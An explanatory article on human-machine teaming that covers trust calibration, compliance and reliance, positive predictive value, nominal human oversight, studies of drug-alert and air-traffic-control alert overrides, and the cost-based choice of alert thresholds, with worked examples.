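# Human-machine teaming when people ignore automation: trust, transparency and oversight that works

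## What human-machine teaming is, and how it fails

In human-machine teaming, people and an automated system share a task, and each depends on what the other does. For example, a hospital program checks a new prescription against the patient's other drugs, and a nurse decides how to respond to any warning. Similarly, a coding agent (software that writes and runs code with little supervision) proposes a command, and a developer approves or rejects it. Researchers have studied such teams for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, usually calling the subject human-automation interaction. Much of their work examines how people fail to do their part.

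In one invented example, a nurse has seen the same kind of drug warning many times this week, nearly always about a combination the doctor chose on purpose, and she closes it before reading which drugs it names. In another, a developer has approved forty harmless commands since the morning, and he clicks "allow" on the next one while reading a message from a colleague. In a log, their decisions would look like opposites, since she dismissed a warning and he approved a command. But neither of them checked, so she would have closed a warning about a lethal combination just as quickly, and he would have allowed a command that wiped the company's database.

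### Teammate or tool

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of US experts wrote with military operations in mind, describes a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a particular goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and can work interdependently. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical articles, also requires some self-direction. By these standards, the coding agent can reasonably be called a team member, but the drug checker hardly can. The drug checker is closer to a gun, helmet or map, which the National Academies report excludes as team members in its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. A soldier may depend heavily on a map, but the map has no part in understanding the task.

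The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. In a 2021 work that the committee discusses, he doubts that designers can build the perfect teammate and fears that promising one will mislead users. He prefers the terms "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. The committee grants that the AI systems of its day fell well short of good teammates, but it defends the metaphor because designers who think of a team must ask what each member needs to know, who backs up whom, and how they coordinate. A teammate need not be human (armies have long worked with dogs) or have equal authority, and calling software a teammate does not give it control.

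The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Shneiderman worries about what users will expect, while the committee mostly defends a way for designers to think, and it too advises against giving AI systems human-like features. Designers can accept both points by using the idea of a team as a design checklist without using the word to describe the product. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found a similar gap between the term and the technology in the US military, which wanted machines to be partners to its operators when most of its intelligent systems were still tools. The nurse's and the developer's problems start as soon as a person's decision depends on a machine's output, whatever anyone calls the machine.

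### Four words for how people treat automation

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used four terms to classify how people deal with automation. *Use* is choosing to switch automation on or off, as a driver does when setting the cruise control on an empty motorway and cancelling it in town. *Misuse* is depending on automation more than its performance warrants, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a visibly flooded road. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, as many households do when they take the battery out of a smoke alarm because toast keeps setting it off.

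Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. For example, a supermarket might install a dozen self-service tills and leave one attendant to clear the error messages on all of them. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse can also promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may originate in a designer's or manager's decision. The supermarket attendant will soon clear messages without looking at the till, but the people who need training are those who set up the job this way.

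People often neglect one half of what a warning system offers and depend on the other, and the terms misuse and disuse are too coarse to describe this. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) therefore separates two responses. *Compliance* is acting when the system raises an alert, meaning any automated output that asks for a person's attention. *Reliance* is taking the system's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. With a parking sensor, a driver who brakes at the beep is complying, and one who keeps reversing because there is no beep is relying.

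In their research review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) report that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people start to verify each alarm before acting on it. Misses reduce reliance, because people who have seen the system fail to warn them go back to watching for themselves. People can also over-comply, by accepting every suggestion without checking it, or over-rely, by stopping all monitoring while the system is quiet.

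The separation is imperfect, because false alarms can affect reliance too. Drnec and colleagues also cite evidence that people spend excessive time monitoring when fewer than about three quarters of alarms are right. In the earlier experiment that suggested the distinction, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students doing a visual detection task adjusted only partly to how valid a warning indicator was, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. People learn from a system's record, but slowly and incompletely, so a designer should not count on experience alone to teach them when to respond to it.

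### Calibrated trust

Compliance and reliance are behaviors an observer can count, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Safety depends on whether trust is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how well the system performs in the case at hand. Most people manage this with weather forecasts. They pack for a picnic based on tomorrow's forecast but don't make firm plans based on the one for ten days ahead.

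Lee and See give examples of overtrust, which may lead to misuse of automation, and of distrust, which may lead to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and their employers lost much of the benefit.

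Lee and See add two properties that a single rating of "trust in the system" doesn't capture. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's ability; when resolution is poor, a large change in ability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system over its whole life. People can base such trust on what the automation has done so far, how it works, and what its designers made it for. Lee and See consider trust fragile if it rests on only one of these. The nurse has only the first, from the warnings she happens to have seen.

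Trust also predicts behaviour imperfectly. Drnec and colleagues point to studies in which people reported high trust in automation but chose to work by hand, and to others in which people with little trust followed a poor system, particularly when they were busy. Lee and See recognise that an operator may trust automation but not use it, either because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A staff survey on trust is therefore weak evidence of how staff respond to alerts.

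### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which lead people to stop attending to the alarms. Frequent false alarms often result when designers balance them against missed detections without considering how rarely the condition occurs.

A threat is either present or absent, and an alarm either sounds or stays silent. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) uses the standard names for the four possible results: a *hit* (threat, alarm), a *miss* (threat, silence), a *false alarm* (no threat, alarm) and a *correct rejection* (no threat, silence). Four rates can be calculated from these results.

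- The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real events for which the system raises an alert.
- The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of non-events for which it raises one.
- The *base rate*, b, is how often the condition occurs among all cases.
- The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are right.

The person at the screen needs the PPV, since an alert is all that he has to go on. Suppose he screens a large number of cases. Real threats that set off the alarm make up H × b of them. Harmless cases that set it off make up F × (1 − b). These two groups together are all the alarms there are, and the PPV is the share that the real threats have in the total:

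PPV = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given a threat into the probability of a threat given an alarm. Du and colleagues apply it to an airport security officer with a nearly perfect aid. If a bag holds a threat, the alarm sounds 95% of the time. If it does not, the aid stays silent 95% of the time, so F is 5%. One bag in a hundred holds a threat. The formula gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), which is 16%. The same case in whole bags, for an invented total of 10,000, is easier to see:

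| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No threat | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The aid wrongly flags only 5% of harmless bags, yet 84% of its alarms are false because harmless bags far outnumber dangerous ones. People easily confuse these two figures, so a vendor who accurately quotes the 5% can still mislead them. Du and colleagues add that people may also get such problems wrong because they don't know the base rate and have to guess it, or because they know it but don't use it.

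The PPV depends mostly on the base rate. The same aid would have a PPV of 68% if one bag in ten held a threat, but under 2% if one in a thousand did. At the airport's base rate of 1%, the hit rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half of the alarms to be right. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per hazard-free mile gives mostly false warnings.

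Of every 100 bags that set off the alarm, 16 hold a threat, but the officer cannot tell which 16. Du and colleagues infer that, leaving aside the consequences of a missed threat, he need check only 16 of the 100 and can spend the rest of his time on other work. However, if he opened 16 at random, he would expect to find only two or three of the threats. The alarm is still informative, because a bag that sets it off is sixteen times more likely than the average bag to hold a threat, and with a bomb at stake he ought to open all 100. But he will find nothing in 84 of them, day after day, and this is how people learn to ignore an alarm that works.

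### How one workplace can show both failures

In the table's silent column, the aid is right in 9,405 of 9,410 cases, or 99.95% of the time. An officer who learns from experience will come to discount the alarm and depend on the silence. His low compliance and high reliance are consistent, because the aid's silences are right far more often than its alarms.

The same thing happens between functions. In an invented example, 5 in 100 drug alerts on a ward are right, as are 98 in 100 doses from an automated calculator. A nurse who closes every alert unread is right 95 times in 100, and if she accepts every dose unread she is right 98 times in 100. Not looking saves her time in every case and does harm in very few. She may never learn which cases those were if the patient moves to another ward or the harm has other possible causes. A visitor would call her sceptical or credulous depending on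 which system they saw her use.

Lee and See's idea of specificity explains why the same person behaves differently from one screen to the next. Her trust attaches to each function separately, and each has earned a different amount. That trust may be about right on average, but it fails in individual cases, because nothing prompts her to trust the calculator less for a patient whose kidneys do not work. People who do not separate the functions run the opposite risk of trusting the calculator too little because the alerts have a bad reputation.

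Workload has the same effect. Drnec and colleagues describe *automation bias*, which is following an automated output instead of checking the evidence, and suggest that people may do this because it takes the least mental effort. The easiest response is usually to approve a recommendation or close an alert. If effort explains much of this behavior, a campaign to raise staff's trust in "the system" is a poor remedy, since it might get a few more alerts read but would also give people another reason to approve doses without checking them.

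### Human oversight, and oversight in name only

Organisations often try to reduce the risk of automated errors by requiring a person to watch over the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this *human oversight* as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. They can do this only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence alone does not make oversight effective.

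They also distinguish three tasks, of increasing difficulty, that an organisation may give the person. The least demanding is to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Catching individual errors is harder. The most demanding is to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A plan that specifies only "a human in the loop" leaves unclear which of these tasks the person is meant to do.

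*Nominal oversight* is human review that exists on paper but changes few or none of the outcomes it is meant to change. Gaube and colleagues warn of one cause, a design that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control. A caseworker who must sign a computed benefit decision but cannot change it is in that position. The developer could stop the command with one click, but his oversight is nominal because he has stopped reading.

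Nominal oversight is hard to tell from real oversight from the outside. If an agent proposes one harmful command in ten thousand, a careful developer will approve nearly everything, as a careless one would. If 5 in 100 drug alerts are right, a nurse who reads every alert will still override 95 (an *override* is a person's decision to dismiss an alert or to decide against the system's recommendation). Careful and careless people differ only in how they handle the rare wrong output or the rare correct alert, and a count of approvals and overrides does not show that.

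## Finding out whether people ignore a system, and why

A hospital that suspects its staff of ignoring drug alerts will probably check the override rate first, because the software already counts overrides. To learn how often staff were right to dismiss an alert, investigators have to log every alert and the response to it, ask experts to judge a sample, and tabulate the results. They then have to watch and interview the people who use the system.

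### Logging responses and judging a sample

A useful log records the type of alert, the time, the user's role, what the screen showed and what the user did next. It should also cover the minutes before the alert, since the user may already have dealt with the problem.

Splitting the log by alert type takes little work and can change what you conclude from it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers almost 124,000 alerts at a specialist hospital, at three levels of severity. The hospital intercepted the prescription after 97% of mandatory alerts, 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The pooled rate was 33%, which isn't close to the rate at any of the three levels. A manager who saw only that figure might retrain the whole staff, when the obvious place to start is the reminders, which made up 42% of the alerts and had almost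 no effect.

Experts then decide which alerts were right, and they need to agree beforehand on what "right" means. A program may correctly flag two drugs that are on its list of dangerous pairs, though the danger is negligible for this patient at this dose. Or the danger may be real, but the doctor knows about it and has already ordered the blood tests. If an alert counts as right whenever it follows the program's own rule, nearly every alert is right. For a study of neglect, it is better to judge whether a competent person in the user's position should have done something because of the alert. Experts should separately mark alerts that were redundant because the user was already dealing with the danger, since these call for a different remedy.

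At least two experts should judge the same cases, using only what the user could see at the time and without knowing how the patient fared. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found that judges mostly agreed. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. But judges can agree and still be wrong. Each study used its own criteria, the judges relied on whatever was recorded in the patients' charts, and some studies sampled only a tiny fraction of the alerts.

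### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital's drug-checking program raised 1,000 alerts last month. Doctors followed 100 and overrode 900. Two pharmacists review all 100 followed alerts and a random sample of 200 overridden ones. They find that 60 of the followed alerts were correct, but only 10 of the overridden ones in the sample were. Each sampled override represents 4.5 in the log (900 / 200), so the pharmacists estimate that doctors overrode 45 correct alerts and 855 wrong ones.

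| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert right | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Alert wrong | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%. The doctors acted on 60 of the 105 right alerts (57%) and 40 of the 895 wrong ones (4.5%), so they can evidently tell the two apart to some extent. If they had dismissed nine alerts in ten without reading them, they would have acted on about 10% of the right alerts and about 10% of the wrong ones. Doctors who never made a mistake would have overridden only the 895 wrong alerts, a rate of 89.5%, so an override rate of 90% is not by itself evidence of neglect.

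The hospital still has a problem, because its doctors dismissed 43% of the alerts they should have acted on. The size of the problem is uncertain because the estimate of 45 wrongly dismissed alerts is based on ten cases. The 95% margin of error runs from about 25 to 80, so the doctors could have acted on anywhere from 43% to 71% of the correct alerts. Judging more of the overrides would narrow that range.

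The table includes only prescriptions that set off an alert, so it measures compliance. To study reliance, the pharmacists would also have to sample prescriptions that set off no alert. The same layout works for approvals, with one column for commands that a developer allowed and another for those the developer stopped. But harmful commands may be so rare that a sample of 200 contains none, in which case investigators would have to plant some.

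### Watching and asking

The table shows which alerts the doctors got wrong but not why. The reasons users select in the software are a poor guide. Poly and colleagues found that the most common were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", but nobody had confirmed that the doctors did monitor their patients. A busy doctor may also choose whichever reason closes the dialog box fastest.

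Comments in users' own words are more helpful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6% of them and put off another 14.6% until the patient's next visit. The most common reason for overriding (283 cases) was that the user planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, which suggests that the alert often came before the user had a reading worth acting on. Users also typed 98 comments. Some left the decision to another physician, some disagreed with the advice, and some complained that the alert disrupted their work, but the override rate counts these different problems together.

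An alert may also fit badly with how a ward divides its work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks physicians to verify a new patient's home medications and fires if a physician enters the process before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another alert prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment. It is triggered by diagnoses such as depression in the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission, and it gives the nurse nothing to click to make the request.

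Observation can reveal distrust even when a log shows that someone complies with every alert. For *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai visited US facilities, watched alerts during live operations and interviewed staff before analysing any recordings. On one recording, a pilot asks why he gets low-altitude alerts when he flies an approach exactly as published. The controller replies that the safe altitudes in the system are wrong, that he has to pass on the alert anyway, and that he doesn't know if anyone will ever fix the problem.

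Controllers can suppress such alerts by hand, but Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers had reasons not to. Many alerts end before a controller could switch them off, and if an accident followed, people would blame whoever had suppressed the warning. So if staff never switch the alerts off, that doesn't show that they find them useful.

Interviewers will probably learn more by going through a few recent alerts with the person who received them than by asking what that person thinks of the system. For each alert, the interviewer can ask what the person already knew when it appeared and what they could have done about it.

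### What studies of drug alerts found

Doctors override most drug alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug combinations. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, so two hospitals with similar override rates may have very different shares of inappropriate overrides. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but its override rates are in line with the 46.2% to 96.2% that Poly and colleagues found across several kinds of drug alert.

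Poly and colleagues report an equally wide spread in the judges' verdicts. In one of their intensive care studies, the judges considered none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, while in another they approved of 84%. Some of that gap may come from differences in criteria and sampling rather than from the doctors.

Comparing types of alert within one study avoids part of this difficulty. Poly and colleagues give these figures for a 2014 study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues:

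| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose for poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, yet they made far fewer mistakes with them. The study assessed only overrides, so it fills one column of the two-by-two table, but that is enough to calculate an upper limit on the share of warranted alerts that doctors acted on. Out of 100 interaction alerts, doctors wrongly dismissed about 53 (88% of the 60.2 they overrode) and followed about 40. Even if all 40 were right, doctors acted on at most 43% of the interaction alerts that warranted action. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 78% for allergy alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would have tried to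 fix the allergy alerts and left the more dangerous problem with interaction alerts in place.

It is harder to establish whether wrong overrides harm patients, because only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. The clearest figures in Poly and colleagues' review come from intensive care, where Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This association may not be causal, because sicker patients may both attract more difficult alerts and suffer more harm. Still, it suggests that the judges were identifying overrides that mattered.

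### Measuring alert fatigue

Many people would call all of this alert fatigue, but researchers have hardly ever measured it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of physician alerts for a definition that could be used to decide whether alert fatigue was present. The one they found used the number of alerts staff receive, which doesn't measure how staff respond. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

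Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on how people respond. The measure looks for a fall because fatigue should take time to build up. If doctors respond badly to an alert from its first day, the more likely cause is that they misunderstood it or that it is poorly designed. Ray and colleagues make clear that their proposal has not yet been tested.

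The measure can also mislead when most alerts are wrong. In the invented hospital, the doctors responded appropriately to 915 of 1,000 alerts, by following 60 right ones and overriding 855 wrong ones. If they dismissed every alert, they would still respond appropriately to the 895 wrong ones, and the measure would fall only from 91.5% to 89.5%. A hospital that adopts it should therefore separately track the share of right alerts that doctors follow, which would fall from 57% to zero. If staff were dismissing alerts long before anyone kept a log, the hospital has no sound baseline and may have to wait until it changes the system to establish one.

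Without a baseline, comparing override rates across types of alert may help show whether fatigue is the cause. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would be a stronger suspect if people overrode every type at a similar rate, since someone who has stopped reading treats all alerts alike. The rates differed widely in the study by Nanji and colleagues. Ray and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have underestimated the interaction alerts, either through misjudgment or because of the alerts' design. If so, emphasising how severe an interaction is might help more than cutting the number of alerts, which could also remove some that patients need. The comparison assumes that some types of alert deserve more attention than others. If every type were wrong 95% of the time, careful doctors would also override them all at the same rate.

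*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows how much a hospital can learn from an alert log without expert judgment. The alerts concern common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Doctors accepted 60% of the alerts in 2020 and 60% in 2024, and never more than 66% in between, so there is no sign of a lasting decline. Of 882 overrides, 845 concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and only 4% of the rest. They were presumably reading the alerts, or at least the charts, and reasoning that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. The log cannot show whether they were right, but a hospital can use it to decide which cases its experts should review.

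### Air traffic controllers who act before the alert

Laboratory studies generally find that frequent false alerts produce a cry-wolf effect, a weaker or slower response to true alerts because of earlier false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) did not find this effect among working air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, they examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. For each alert, the researchers established whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the two aircraft did come too close.

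Of the 497 alerts, 47% were false. Yet facilities with a larger share of false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true ones, and no more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert. Controllers follow the traffic on radar and plan ahead, so an alert is often about something they have already judged. They can also check an alert at a glance, so they have less need to rely on how accurate past alerts were.

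Five facilities are a weak statistical test, and other differences between them may have hidden an effect. Also, more than half of the alerts were true, compared with about a tenth in the invented hospital. The result is good evidence that a high share of false alerts does not always lead people to neglect true ones, but we can learn little from it about a doctor who has no other way of knowing that two drugs interact.

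The study by Allendoerfer and colleagues helps to explain the result, although its headline figures look much worse. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers matched system data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. These came from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near them.

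| | Alerts with no response | Upper estimate of nuisance or redundant alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, en route | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alerts, terminal | 44% | 81% |
| Low-altitude warnings, en route | 91% | 97% |
| Low-altitude warnings, terminal | 61% | 87% |

None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a breach of the separation rules, nor did any in a larger sample of about 2,000. Often the controller did not need to act. Of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts, 52% had a special status, such as military or training flights whose paths the controllers had agreed in advance. Almost a third of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, while a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds in total to respond.

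When controllers responded to a conflict, 67% of the aircraft received the response before the alert went off. Advisories to pilots about nearby traffic typically came about a minute and a half before the alert. If the researchers had started listening only at the alert, they would have mistaken many of these early responses for a failure to act. When the controller's first response came after the alert and was an instruction to change course, height or speed, the median delay was 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues think that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed before they diverted any aircraft.

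The upper estimates in the table appear to combine the alerts that got no response with the roughly two thirds of the remaining alerts that the controller had anticipated. A shorter paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), counts only the alerts that got no response as unnecessary, so a reader can find both 62% and 87% for the same kind of alert. Wickens and colleagues' 47% is based on whether the predicted conflict was real, and a controller may already know about a real conflict before the alert.

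The FAA study classes an alert as a nuisance if nobody responded and nothing went wrong, so it cannot distinguish a controller who missed a real warning and was lucky from one who rightly ignored it. Any hospital could repeat this mistake. Allendoerfer and colleagues admit that they cannot know what a controller knew at the time. Their figures are strong evidence that alerts were redundant, but weak evidence that controllers neglected them. They also warn that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but they base this on research in other fields and do not test it with their own data.

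### Telling the causes apart

Low PPV and distrust are the easiest causes to confuse, because both produce a high override rate. The two-by-two table helps separate them. If low PPV is the only problem, people dismiss false alerts but still act on most of the correct ones. If they distrust the system, they also dismiss correct alerts, even of a type that is usually correct. Low PPV can lead to distrust. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians overlook true alerts. Distrust may also spread from one alert to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) raises the case of a conflict alarm that is often false and sounds the same as other alarms, so controllers come to disregard them all.

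To detect the effect of workload, investigators should compare the same people on quiet and busy shifts, since comparing wards would mix the effect of workload with differences in patients and staff. Most systems will have several of these causes at once, often in different types of alert, so it makes sense to fill in the table below separately for each type.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
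|---|---|---|
| Low PPV | Experts find most alerts wrong; users dismiss these but act on most of the right ones | Improve the detection rule or change its threshold |
| Redundancy | Users act before the alert, or already know what it tells them | Withhold the alert once the user has acted |
| No possible action | Users do nothing even after right alerts on quiet shifts; comments assign the decision to someone else | Send the alert to a person who can act, and include the action in it |
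| Bad timing | Users dismiss the alert but later do what it asked, or say that they lack the information to decide | Move the alert to the moment of decision |
| Workload | The same users dismiss more right alerts on busy shifts | Reduce competing tasks, add staff at peak times and hold back minor alerts |
| Distrust | Users dismiss right alerts even from reliable types; in interviews they recall past errors | Correct known faults, then show users the system's record and reasons |

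## Setting the threshold for an alert

Most detectors calculate a score for each case, such as the probability that a patient is developing a serious infection, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A hospital that finds a low PPV in its log can raise that threshold without replacing the detector. A higher threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, so whoever sets it has to weigh fewer false alarms against more missed cases.

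### Why cautious thresholds produce mostly false alerts

Designers of safety systems usually set the threshold low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, attribute the large number of false alarms in safety-related work to this *fail-safe approach*. The system raises an alarm at the slightest deviation from the normal state, so most of its alarms are false.

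Suppose a hospital program screens 10,000 cases, 50 of which involve the event it is meant to detect. The hospital can choose a low threshold, A, or a higher one, B. The figures are invented, and the PPV comes from the formula in the first section.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Right alerts | 45 | 35 |
| False alerts | 995 | about 100 |
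| PPV | 4.3% | 26% |

Harmless cases outnumber events by 199 to 1, so each percentage point on the false-alarm rate adds about 100 false alerts, while each point on the hit rate adds only 0.5 correct alerts on average. If the hospital moves from B to A, the hit rate rises from 70% to 90%, but staff get about 905 more alerts, of which ten are correct. A designer who looks only at the hit rates would miss that 99% of the extra alerts are false.

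### The cost rule

A low threshold can still be the right choice, because a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. Decision theory gives a rule for weighing the two. Let *p* be the probability that the event is present, given everything the detector has measured. Let C_FA be the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a miss, and assume that correct alerts and correct silences do no harm.

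If the system raises an alert, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, it will be wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_miss), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

alert when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

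If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should raise an alert when the event is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. In this last case, the system should raise an alert even when there is almost a 99% chance that it is false.

The threshold for the probability p depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. But p depends on the base rate, so a hospital that sets its threshold on a raw score instead of p has to reset it when it moves the program to a ward with a different base rate.

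The same reasoning can settle the choice between A and B. Threshold A prevents ten misses but adds about 895 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss does more harm than about 90 false alarms. If a false alarm takes two minutes of a nurse's time, 90 of them take three hours. Most hospitals would spend three hours of nursing time to catch one error that could kill a patient, so most would choose A.

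This calculation assumes that staff act on every alert and treats alerts as independent, although a false alarm may weaken the response to the next one. Suppose staff answer 20% of alerts under A and 60% under B, whether the alerts are true or false. They then act on 9 of the 50 events under A and 21 under B, but they answer 208 alerts under A and only 81 under B. A gives them more work and a worse result, so B is the better choice however missed events are weighed against false alarms.

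For A to match B, its response rate must be at least 78% of B's (35 / 45). If staff answer 60% of B's alerts, they would have to answer at least 47% of A's. The comparison depends on the response to true alerts, so staff who can quickly tell true alerts from false ones may do well under A even if they dismiss most of its alerts.

If staff had kept answering 60% of alerts under A, they would have acted on 27 events instead of 9. The 895 extra false alarms therefore led staff to miss 18 events, about one for every 50 false alarms, and also took up nurses' time. A hospital that includes only the time in C_FA will set its threshold too low. But it can hardly know in advance how many events staff will miss, since this depends on how they will respond to a threshold they have not yet worked with.

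### How people respond to less reliable alarms

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how responses change with the PPV in four laboratory experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they did mental arithmetic to order supplies while inspecting containers of the finished product with the help of an alarm system. When a red light indicated that a container was faulty, they could send it back for rework or let it pass.

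The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group. The experimenters varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which gave five groups with PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each wrong decision. They then saw the system's actual error figures, so they knew how reliable their alarms were. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a sound container. Part of their pay depended on their points.

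In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10% and nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. At the lower PPVs, participants behaved very differently from one another, although their average response rate was close to the PPV, as if everyone were *probability matching* (answering roughly the same share of alarms as are right). Among the 35 participants with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. With PPVs of 70% and 90%, 16 of 21 answered nearly every alarm.

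All-or-nothing responding earned the most points. Because both errors carried the same penalty, the participant's threshold was a PPV of 50%, and it was best to answer every alarm above it and none below it. When the PPV is 30%, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, compared with only 58% for someone who answers a random 30% of the alarms (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The participants who mixed their responses answered even more alarms than they would have by matching their response rate to the PPV, for example 66% when the PPV was 50%. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were probably hesitant to simply ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise.

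The cry-wolf effect can thus be sensible for the person who shows it. In this experiment, participants whose alarms had low PPVs also completed more of their arithmetic, because they spent less time on alarms. In a real workplace, however, designers and users may apply the same rule but weigh misses and false alarms differently. A designer may count a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A nurse loses her own time to each false alarm and seldom learns of a miss, so she may behave as though a miss were only ten times as bad. By the cost rule, she should then ignore any alert with a PPV below 9%. She would therefore ignore every alert from threshold A, which has a PPV of 4.3%, and answer every alert from threshold B.

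### What changes when people can check

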